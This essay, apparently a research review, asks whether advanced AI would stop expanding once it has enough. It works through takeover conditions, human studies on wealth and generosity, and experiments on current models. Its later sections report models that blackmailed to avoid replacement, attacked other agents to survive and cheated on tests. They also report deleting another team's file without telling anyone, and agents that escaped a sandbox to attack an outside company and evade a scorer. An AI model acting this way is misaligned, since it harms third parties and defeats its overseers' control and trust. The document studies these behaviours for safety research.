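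An AI that wants paperclips would decide whether to keep that goal while it still has it. If it picks the option it predicts will lead to the most paperclips, it will usually keep the goal. The "timing problem" does not contradict this prediction, because it concerns what rationality forbids, not what an AI will probably do. Gallow's analysis supports the prediction for many simple decisions. Even if some AIs did drop their goals freely, humans would not clearly benefit, since a kind AI could drop its kindness as easily as a paperclip maximiser could lose interest in paperclips.

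A more general problem with arguments about random goals is that nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has observed that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but this is a poor reason to expect a car not to start. The outcome depends on how well developers can control the goals their systems end up with, and we cannot learn that from a theorem about random agents.

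### What has to hold before an AI prefers takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the conditions under which a rational AI would try to take over the world:

1. It can make complicated plans, its plans guide what it does, and it follows them consistently enough to finish.
2. The plans it considers include takeover, which means it must understand how a takeover could work and what it would gain.
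3. It cares about causing some outcome in the world.
4. It cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and pay off. An AI that must bring coffee within five minutes gains nothing from power that takes a week to seize.
5. Its incentives, taken together, favour takeover over its best peaceful alternative.

Carlsmith thinks developers will aim for most of the first four, because an AI needs them to run a company or carry out a research project. The argument is weakest for the time horizon, because a company may want an AI that plans a year ahead, but building one to do that does not by itself make it care about the next billion years.

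The last condition depends on five quantities. Let S be how much the AI values the result of a successful takeover, F how much it values the result of a failed one, and B how much it values its best peaceful option. Let p be its chance of success, and let I be its inhibition, meaning how strongly it objects to the things it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. One simple way to combine them is to say that the AI attempts a takeover only if

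pS + (1 − p)F − I > B

Suppose the AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and not trying at 0.5. Without any inhibition, it needs a better than 50 percent chance of success before it will try. If inhibition lowers the value of trying by 0.3, it needs more than 80 percent. If inhibition lowers it by 0.5 or more, no chance of success is high enough.

Most of the reasons for restraint in earlier sections, including payment, punishment and risk aversion, stop working once an AI is certain to win. A strong enough inhibition against killing people, which is a form of moral restraint, still works in that case and could restrain even an AI with enormous ambitions.

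The standard pessimistic argument, as Carlsmith describes it, deals with this by assuming that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and even a slight ambition can be enough to motivate a takeover, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Inhibitions matter less too, because an AI that objects to one method can look for another. An AI trained not to lie, for example, might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as lying. If there were 100 independent routes to power and training had a 99 percent chance of closing each one, the chance of closing them all would be only about 37 percent, compared with about 90 percent for ten routes.

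An AI might also refuse to kill anyone itself but be willing to design a successor that would. Developers could try to broaden its inhibitions, but an AI that objects to too many things is not much use to them.

If takeover is difficult, an AI with a moderate chance of success has to consider what it would lose by failing and how good its peaceful options are. It also has fewer routes to power, so developers have fewer to close. Carlsmith thinks that even rough training against obvious misconduct might then be enough. He considers these weaker AIs especially important because they could help people make later ones safe.

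The same calculation gives much less reason to expect an AI to stop expanding, because mining an unowned asteroid may involve nothing it has learned to avoid.

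## Whether wealth makes people and societies more restrained

Arguments about what agents in general would do leave plenty of room for disagreement, but we can observe how humans have behaved. If the price-of-decency model describes them, people with diminishing returns to wealth should treat others better as they get richer, even if they care about them no more than before. The best test would be to observe the same people with more money and with less. Most researchers have instead compared rich people with poor ones, who also differ in education, work and upbringing, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of money.

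### Comparing rich people with poor people

The most famous result counts against the hopeful argument. In *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved worse than lower-class people. In the first two, observers stood beside Californian roads and judged drivers' status by their cars. At a junction with four stop signs, 12.4 percent of 274 drivers went before their turn. At a pedestrian crossing, 34.9 percent of 152 drivers failed to stop for a member of the research team. Drivers of higher-status cars did these things most often, although only 5 of the cars at the crossing belonged to the lowest of the five status groups.

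In another study, participants watched a computer roll a die five times and reported their own total. A higher total gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. The computer had fixed every total at 12, so anyone who reported more was cheating. People who placed themselves higher on the social ladder exaggerated more.

One of the seven studies changed how high in society people felt, though none changed how much money they had. Participants compared themselves with people at the very top or the very bottom, and could then take sweets from a jar meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Those who compared themselves with the bottom, and so felt higher in society, took 1.17 sweets on average, while the others took 0.60.

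Piff and colleagues suggested that wealth makes people less dependent on others and more inclined to think well of greed. If that were right, an AI that depended on nobody would be alarming. But other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the results. Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both road studies with enough drivers to detect the original effects and found no sign that higher-status people behaved worse. Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, repeated the seventh study four times, with 941 participants in total. They asked people how likely they would be to do things like use office supplies for private purposes or hide benefits from clients. Higher status did not predict greater willingness to do such things in any of the four studies, and in one it predicted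 less.

The largest replication project, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025), recruited 33,536 people. One of the studies it repeated was Piff's imaginary salary negotiation, in which an employer can hide from a job candidate that the job will soon disappear. Upper-class participants were slightly more honest than others in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. But upper-class people scored higher on narcissism and feelings of entitlement in three of the four countries, so these traits need not lead to worse conduct.

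*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used existing surveys of representative samples in Germany, the United States and other countries. Across eight studies, higher-class people mostly gave, volunteered and helped more. In the German data, which covered 9,363 households, higher-class people were much more likely to donate to charity and on average donated a larger share of their income.

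That last finding contradicts a common belief that the poor give a larger share of their income. In one set of American figures, the poorest donors gave 4.3 percent of their income and the richest gave 2.1 percent. But those figures leave out households that gave nothing, which are more common among the poor. If 20 percent of poor households and 80 percent of rich ones donated at those rates, the average across all households would be about 0.9 percent of income for the poor and 1.7 percent for the rich.

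Money is easier to give away when you have more of it, so donations are a poor measure of who cares more. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, looked for a favour that would be about equally easy for everyone. In a Dutch city, they deliberately misdelivered envelopes to 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. Each envelope was thin enough to see through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could use.

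| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 77 percent | 28 percent |
| Transfer card | 86 percent | 48 percent |

Nobody in the study knew that researchers were watching, so the rich households were not returning envelopes to impress them. Some of the gap seems to have come from financial pressure. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After Andreoni and colleagues allowed for this and for the distance to a mailbox, the gap for transfer cards was still 31 points. Education might explain part of the remaining gap. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports a similar experiment with lost letters in different suburbs, in which return rates correlated with residents' education and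 occupations, but not consistently with their economic resources.

In *Social class and prosociality*, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more helpful and generous, with a correlation of 0.065, which means that social class accounts for about 0.4 percent of the differences between people in these traits. The correlation was 0.079 for actual help and 0.039 for intentions to help. In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, a summary for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wu's team takes this gap to mean that the classes differ mainly in their ability to help.

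The correlation was also higher when other people could see what someone did (0.065) than in private (0.016). Few studies made this comparison, and the Dutch households behaved well without an obvious audience. Still, the rich may be generous partly to gain a good reputation, which would be of little use to an AI that had nobody left to impress.

Wrongdoing is even harder to compare across classes than helping, because the opportunities for it and the gains from it differ by class, as *Social class and unethical behavior* points out. For example, a cleaner has no chance to falsify a company's accounts, and a finance director would gain little from stealing soap. A fair comparison would have to offer both people the same opportunity and the same gain.

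### Giving the same people more money

Some farming communities provide a nearly ideal test, because their members are poor before each harvest and better off after it. Aksoy and Palma (2019), in *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, studied low-income coffee farmers in an isolated Guatemalan village, where a five-month harvest is followed by seven lean months. Aksoy and Palma ran the same experiment in both seasons and found that scarcity had no significant effect on how much the farmers cheated for their own benefit.

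In Word&Way's *It's Not for the Money. Scammers Cheat Because They're Cheaters*, Palma concluded that people inclined to cheat will do so whether they are rich or poor. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because farmers in a poor village are not wealthy even in a good season, and these farmers knew that the lean months would return.

Aksoy told AgriLife Today in *Cheater, cheater* (2019) that other researchers had reached the same conclusion with rice farmers in Thailand. But *Poverty negates the impact of social norms on cheating*, the paper on those farmers, suggests that poverty mattered in a less direct way. People who would cheat about as much in either season may still be easier to influence when they are less short of money.

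A harsher loss of income had a much clearer effect in Kenya. *Hitting Rock Bottom* reports an experiment in which 5,664 people had a chance to cheat for money. They were randomly assigned to be interviewed before or during the Covid-19 crisis, when monthly earnings fell by 51 percent. Cheating rose sharply during the crisis and kept rising as the hardship continued. The pandemic changed more than people's incomes, but the effect was largest among those who had lost most, and reminding people of their finances made it stronger. The two results may differ because coffee farmers can plan for a lean season that comes every year, whereas few Kenyans could have planned for the pandemic.

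Scarcity can also weaken the enforcement of sharing without reducing sharing itself. In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, Bartoš tested the same Afghan subsistence farmers in lean and plentiful seasons. In one game, farmers could share money with someone who had no say, and they gave about the same amount in both seasons. In another, onlookers could punish people who refused to share, and they punished less in the lean season. Plenty may therefore improve conduct partly by making people more willing to punish those who don't share.

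The cleanest experiment involved very small sums. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, randomly assigned 958 people online to receive either $0.50 or $2 and let them share it with a partner who had nothing. Those with $2 gave away $0.68 on average, and those with $0.50 gave away $0.20. The richer group gave over three times as much money but a slightly smaller share of what they had, 34 percent instead of 40.

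For some participants, the partner could reject the offer and cancel both payouts. Participants with $2 gave $0.80 to a partner who had this power and $0.55 to one who did not. The $0.80 therefore includes some instrumental restraint. But participants still gave over a quarter of their money to strangers who could not penalize them, which is hard to explain without concern for others or a sense of fairness.

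The studies that vary money therefore give the affordability argument some support. Sudden hardship can make people behave worse, and people with more to share give more. But these studies tested only relief from poverty or bonuses of a dollar or two. Nobody has randomly assigned large fortunes to test whether people who are already rich become kinder as they get richer.

### Growth and tolerance

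The economist Benjamin Friedman's 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* makes the best-known case that societies behave better as they prosper. He argues that people judge how well they are doing against their own past and against those around them. When most people live better than they used to, they care less about staying ahead of their neighbours, so they are less inclined to resist immigrants or minorities who are catching up. When incomes stagnate, the comparison with neighbours matters more and people become less generous. For instance, the United States passed its great civil rights laws during the boom of the 1960s, while racial segregation spread after the hard times of the late nineteenth century. Friedman acknowledges that the Great Depression does not fit the pattern, because it brought the New Deal.

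Friedman's history has the same weakness as Hall's comparison of countries, since tolerance can also help an economy grow. Even if he is right that rising incomes make people tolerant, his theory fits badly with the hope that an AI will be kind once it has enough, because a high income that has stopped rising would not have the same effect. On his account, a rich society that decided it had enough would risk becoming intolerant. An AI that worked the same way would be kind to its neighbours only while it kept expanding.

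Others doubt that there has been any steady moral progress for wealth to explain. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern argues that people who describe an expanding moral circle count the beings who have entered it and forget those who have left, such as gods and ancestors. The ancient Greeks gave their gods property, food and a say in affairs of state. Many societies made offerings to their ancestors and held land on their behalf. Modern people sell the family estate for a good enough price, and museums and paint-makers have taken Egyptian mummies, so Gwern suggests that the dead may be worse off now than ever before.

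The obvious reply is that gods do not exist and the dead cannot suffer, so nobody was hurt when they lost their standing. Gwern accepts that changed beliefs explain many of the exclusions, but uses this against the idea of progress. C. S. Lewis observed that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have become better informed, not more merciful. *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, an essay that discusses Gwern's argument, agrees that a wider circle is not always better, but adds that much progress has consisted of giving more weight to people already inside it, such as women.

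One of Gwern's examples is uncomfortably close to the position humans might be in. In 1379 William of Wykeham, a rich bishop, founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its members would pray for his soul forever. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed. The college survives, but it now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for him. The main reason is surely that most of its members stopped believing their prayers would help him, and he was no longer alive to hold them to his terms. An AI could drop a promise to its makers in the same way if it came to think the promise rested on a mistake.

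Gwern also gives an example that supports the affordability argument. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, though many of its citizens have spied for other countries. Gwern suspects this is because the country is so secure that a traitor can do it little harm. It did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for nuclear espionage, when losing those secrets seemed to threaten its survival. If Gwern is right, the country is lenient because it is secure and would stop being lenient if the danger returned.

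A rich society may still treat people badly, even when they pose no threat. Gwern quotes the writer Adam Gopnik's estimate that at least 50,000 men wake up in solitary confinement every day in the United States, one of the richest countries in history.

### Conquest, consumption and birth rates

Kinder treatment and slower expansion do not always go together. In the nineteenth century, Britain was among the richest countries in the world. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire and pay the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of a year's government spending. That was a large sacrifice for a moral cause, even though the money went to the wrong people. In the same century, Britain went to war with China to protect the opium trade and extended its rule over India and much of Africa. By about 1920 it governed roughly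 a quarter of the world's land and people.

European countries became far richer after 1945 and gave up nearly all their colonies, which looks more encouraging. But the war had exhausted them, independence movements had made colonial rule expensive, and they could buy raw materials without governing the places that produced them. Moral change surely helped too, but it is hard to say how much of the retreat it would have brought about if the colonies had still been profitable.

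Falling birth rates are the best historical evidence that wealth can slow growth. Women worldwide averaged about five children around 1960 and now average a little over two. In South Korea, which went from poverty to wealth in that time, the average fell from about six to below one. People with ample food and medicine now have far fewer children than they could raise, which an observer who knew only that humans evolved to reproduce might not have expected. A drive to multiply therefore does not necessarily persist once people are prosperous.

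Several things other than satisfied wants can explain why rich people have fewer children. Raising a child takes years of a parent's time, which becomes more valuable as wages rise. Women with more education and better contraception have more choice, and parents who expect their children to survive don't need to have extra ones. People with smaller families may still want more of other things, such as a bigger house, a second car and a long flight every summer. Gwern suggests that low birth rates, together with high debts and the depletion of natural resources, might indicate a disregard for descendants.

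Total consumption has kept rising. According to the UN Environment Programme, the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and more than 100 billion in 2024, while the population slightly more than doubled. People in rich countries each use about six times as much material as people in poor ones. Some rich countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, which shows that consumption can become cleaner but gives little reason to think people have begun to want less.

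Meat is the clearest example of how people can become kinder without consuming less. World production has risen about fivefold since 1961, roughly twice as fast as the population, because people usually eat more meat as they get richer. Culture can weaken this link, as in India, where many people are vegetarian. Humans now slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, over ten times as many as in 1961. Over the same period, some of the richest countries have passed laws to treat farm animals better, and the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012. Hens in rich countries may be somewhat better off than they would have been in 1990, but as people have grown richer, they have kept far more birds in sheds.

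### What can carry over to an AI

Stark and colleagues' participants gave money to powerless strangers whether they had 50 cents or two dollars, because most people already have some concern for others or some attachment to fairness. Humans evolved in groups whose members relied on one another, and they feel pity, guilt and shame. Extra wealth gives them more means to act on those feelings. An agent without any such concern would have kept all the money in both cases. If an AI has a little kindness and gets diminishing returns from additional resources, the human evidence is a modest reason to expect it to act more kindly when it has plenty, but studies of people cannot establish that an AI has any kindness.

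Much of the restraint in the human record also depends on institutions. A rich household that returns a stranger's banknote lives in a country with courts and police, among neighbours whose opinion matters to it. Its members learned to behave under those conditions and may keep the habit when nobody is watching. Wealthy societies can also afford better courts. An AI stronger than every government would face no such pressure unless it came from other AIs, and it might never have formed the habit.

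Where wealth has made people more restrained, they have also been roughly equal in power. Even a billionaire is one person who sleeps, can fall ill and needs the cooperation of thousands of others. The gap between a superintelligence and humanity would be closer to the gap between an empire and its colonies, or between people and chickens. In those cases, greater wealth did much less to protect the weak. The colonies could at least resist and appeal to the conscience of voters in the ruling country, while chickens have had to rely on people who took up their cause.

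A pregnancy lasts nine months however rich the parents are, but an AI could copy itself in minutes and put each copy to work at once. The time and effort that discourage people from having large families would therefore barely apply to it. Small families are also weak evidence that an AI would stop pursuing something it wanted. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but that doesn't mean they want as many children as possible.

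Some of the worst human behaviour may not carry over to AIs either. The builders of empires wanted glory and feared that rival nations would take territory first, and Friedman's theory depends on people minding when their neighbours catch up. If AIs lack human feelings about rank, as Hall hopes, they will also lack one of the oldest motives for conquest, though they might still want the land.

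## How present AI systems behave when resources are scarce or plentiful

Studies of people cannot settle how an AI would behave, but researchers can also observe AI models in situations of need or plenty. They usually set up a language model as an agent. A program describes a situation in words, the model answers with an action, and the program works out what happens next. If the hopeful answer is right, such agents should behave better when they have plenty than when they are short of something. If the argument from intelligence is right, more capable models should restrain themselves more.

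### Threat and scarcity

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid with scattered food and tested eight models in all. Each agent used up energy every turn and died when it ran out. It could eat, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions listed these actions but set no goal, not even survival.

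In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used one unit a turn, so neither could last long. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 percent of trials although it was running out of energy too.

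These percentages imply only six trials per model, so 83 percent means five out of six. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o has a genuine survival instinct when it doesn't think it is playing a game. But if one sentence can change its behavior so much, the model may only be writing what a starving character would plausibly do. The study also has no matching trials in which the same two agents had plenty to eat, so it can't show how much of the violence came from hunger.

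In another test, agents were told to collect treasure that lay across a lethal poison zone, and four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials. Their refusals look like self-preservation, but refusing in this case harms nobody else.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests of 2025 are better evidence that a threat can make a model behave worse. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials. GPT-4.1 tried to blackmail him in 80 percent, though it never attacked anyone on Masumori and Ikegami's grid. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, most models blackmailed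 nobody.

The scenario was contrived, since it gave the model a damaging secret and left it few other ways to protect itself. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of trials where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test.

Scarcity can also cause harm without any agent attacking another. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model share an energy reserve that refilled more slowly if they ran it too low. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Each copy's goal was to keep its own electricity supply going, and the copies could not communicate. When the four together needed no more than the reserve could replace, all three models preserved it. When they needed 10 or 20 percent more, all three ran it down and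 later ran short of electricity themselves.

The copies could have cut their own use enough to let the reserve recover, but they did not. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even a selfish agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would have kept the reserve going, so the models behaved like less patient agents. In Thompson's games, impatience turns a ruler who taxes into one who plunders. However, two of the three models were small, cheap versions, and none of the agents could make agreements or punish one another, as people who share a fishery or a pasture often do.

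### Plenty

The agents that preserved the energy reserve in good times may not have been restraining themselves. An agent that always asked for roughly what it needed, without considering the others, would preserve the reserve when needs were low and drain it when they were high. In the worse of the two shortages, the copies needed 1.2 times the most that the reserve could replace in a round. In the early rounds they asked for 1.21 times that maximum, averaged across the three models. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48, so at least one seems to have asked for more than it needed.

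Masumori and Ikegami's grid simulations allow a rough comparison of the same model when food is scarce and when it is plentiful. In a longer simulation with regular food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy, though they still occasionally killed one another. In the starvation test, they shared in only one trial out of six when the instructions called it a game, and never otherwise. The increase in sharing fits the prediction that plenty improves conduct, but the two tests also differed in length and in the number of agents. GPT-4.1-mini agents shared very little even when well fed, and spent their energy trying to reproduce.

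There is less evidence that agents stop growing when resources are plentiful. When Masumori and Ikegami gave GPT-4o-mini agents abundant food and disabled sharing and attacks, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps. They tested only this one cheap model because unlimited growth would have made the others too expensive to run. One agent in their records held 343 units of energy, enough to stand still for more than 300 turns. It stayed where it was that turn but noted that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation".

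In a world with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped roaming once they had plenty, while GPT-4o agents went on exploring. The first group's behavior resembles that of an AI that is satisfied once it has enough, but the group had also reached the researchers' limit of 60 agents and could not grow further. The instructions may also have encouraged growth, because they offered reproduction as an option every turn, and a model with no other goal could easily take reproduction to be the goal.

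Researchers could run a cleaner test by adapting Stark and colleagues' experiment on people. They could randomly give the same model a small or a large sum and let it share with a partner who cannot retaliate. Mallen's trial of satisfying a model's wants was far too small to answer the question.

### Whether more capable models restrain themselves more

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that ability helps, using a simulation of shared resources called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons, but the fish die out if fewer than 5 tons remain. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month and each ends the year with 120 tons. If they take everything at once, each gets 20 tons.

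Several of the 15 models emptied the resource in the first month every time, and most never kept it going for the full year. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the year in 8 of 15 runs, while Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 in 1. All of these models are now obsolete, but the explanation for their failures is still useful. Piatti and colleagues found that most models failed because they could not work out how their catch would later affect the lake. Better planners held back because it got them more fish, which is instrumental restraint.

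The agents' restraint was fragile, and when a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made success more likely. Although this is a moral argument, it may have worked by supplying a calculation the agents had not made, of the combined effect of their choices.

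Better reasoning can make a model less cooperative when selfishness is rewarded. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics and planning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado gave each player in a group 100 points to keep or put into a common pool, which they doubled and divided equally among the players. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did best by keeping its own points. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed only 20 percent of the time.

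This result is compatible with GovSim's. A better reasoner is more likely to see what serves its own interests, which was restraint in GovSim's lake and keeping the points in Li and Shirado's game. But self-interested calculation probably doesn't fully explain the results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models also did badly in a repeated game where players could pay to punish free-riders, so that cooperation could have benefited everyone. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with a single correct answer, and o1 may have given the textbook solution to a familiar game. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who review this and later work, say only that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

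*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tries to measure more directly what models value. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single utility function described their choices better. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal protection predicts. Some models valued themselves above some humans. If these findings hold up, greater ability makes an AI more like the agents in the pessimists' arguments, but it doesn't determine whether the AI's values are kind.

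Critics doubt that the method measures values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) retested the widely reported result that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When the model was allowed to say it had no preference, it usually did. Forcing a model to choose can make a slight bias in wording look like a firm conviction. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model may say it would refuse something and then do it.

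Cheating on assigned work is a less direct test of restraint, but researchers have measured it in many more models, including the latest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, describes models doing hacking exercises with set rules. Some looked up the answers online, and others attacked systems they had no permission to touch. When a set-up mistake made one exercise impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

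According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, all five models that AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI found no clear trend with capability, and thinks a model's training substantially affects how often it cheats. The true rates may be higher because AISI's automated monitor could miss attempts.

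A much wider gap appeared in December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

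| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but it could explain some of the smaller ones, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The spread shows that developers can build capable agents that don't cheat often. A developer's models can also change quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

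GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in ability, but they also come from different companies with different data, rewards and safety training, so the table does not prove that ability brings restraint. To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would need models that differ in size but are otherwise trained the same way. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy.

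A low rate of cheating also doesn't show why a model holds back. It might have no interest in cheating, expect to be caught, or recognise that it is being tested. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean about 8,000 cases of cheating in a million tasks.

### Restraint that comes from training

The studies in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* tested people's beliefs about AI and did not test any models. In one, people who read optimistic expert forecasts of future AI's intelligence rated such AI as more moral and more trustworthy, but also as more dangerous. The paper cites evidence that more capable models now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. It attributes this largely to expensive safety work, and says that equally capable models without such training do not agree as closely.

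Much of this work starts from a written code. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, barred models from treating self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power as goals in themselves. Anthropic's document for Claude contains a similar rule against gathering more resources than a task requires. In training, developers use such codes to judge a model's answers and adjust the model to give more of the answers they approve of. A model trained this way that declines a chance to collect computing power is probably doing what its developer trained it to do, so its behaviour is weak evidence that restraint arises by itself.

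Training can have a large effect on how often a model secretly breaks its instructions. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against doing so. In their tests, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and this awareness probably explains part of the improvement.

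Rules can also help when they appear only in a model's task instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Listing forbidden methods and threatening automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and some cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the systems that ran the test. Each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

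An agent that behaves well alone may not do so when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94 percent copied it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A test of single agents, such as Gray Swan's, could therefore badly underestimate how often the same agents would cheat in a team.

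Misconduct can come from training too, because a model that cheats successfully gets the same reward as one that does the work. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. High rates of cheating are therefore no better evidence of what an AI would be like if nobody had shaped it. Testing a model before its safety training would not solve the problem, because such a model mainly continues whatever text it receives and can play a virtuous character or a criminal equally well.

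### No chance to expand without limit

No current model has had the chance to expand without limit. Masumori and Ikegami capped their mixed population at 60 agents, and the agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* had a fixed demand for electricity, so extra reserves were no use to them. Outside the laboratory, models run on computers that companies own and can switch off. An AI may leave resources alone because it doesn't want them, because its training forbids taking them, or because it has no realistic way to get them. Researchers can't yet distinguish these reasons by experiment at the scale of unlimited expansion. A model that turns down an extra server in a test gives up very little, and it may behave differently when it could take vastly more and nobody could stop it.

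The closest real case so far happened in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from the closed environment OpenAI had placed them in and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The agents took unauthorized access to get a better score on an assigned test. They exceeded their limits even though a limited amount of resources could have satisfied that goal.

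## Whether restrained AIs would be displaced by expanding ones

If some AIs stopped once they had enough, for any of the reasons in earlier sections, they would share the universe with others that kept growing. The growing AIs could end up with almost everything, even if they were rare at first.

Suppose restrained AIs hold 99 percent of the resources AIs hold and never take more, while expanders hold 1 percent and grow by 1 percent a year. The two groups are equal after about 460 years, and the expanders hold 99 percent after about 920. The typical AI is then an expander, even though no restrained AI has changed its mind or lost anything.

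Growth of 1 percent a year could not last in space. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that each newcomer takes up room, so later ones have to travel further. At 1 percent a year, an AI with one star would have 100 billion after about 2,500 years, yet light needs about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If an AI's frontier advances at a steady speed, its territory grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate falls below 1 percent a year after 300 years and to 0.003 percent after 100,000. An AI that stays put still ends up with a share close to zero, but this takes much longer than it would if its rivals kept growing at 1 percent a year.

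A restrained AI can be outnumbered by expanding ones without being displaced. If it has one star, it can keep using that star as it likes until a stronger neighbour decides to take it. Any humans the restrained AI had spared would then depend on the neighbour's values too.

### Competition at the frontier

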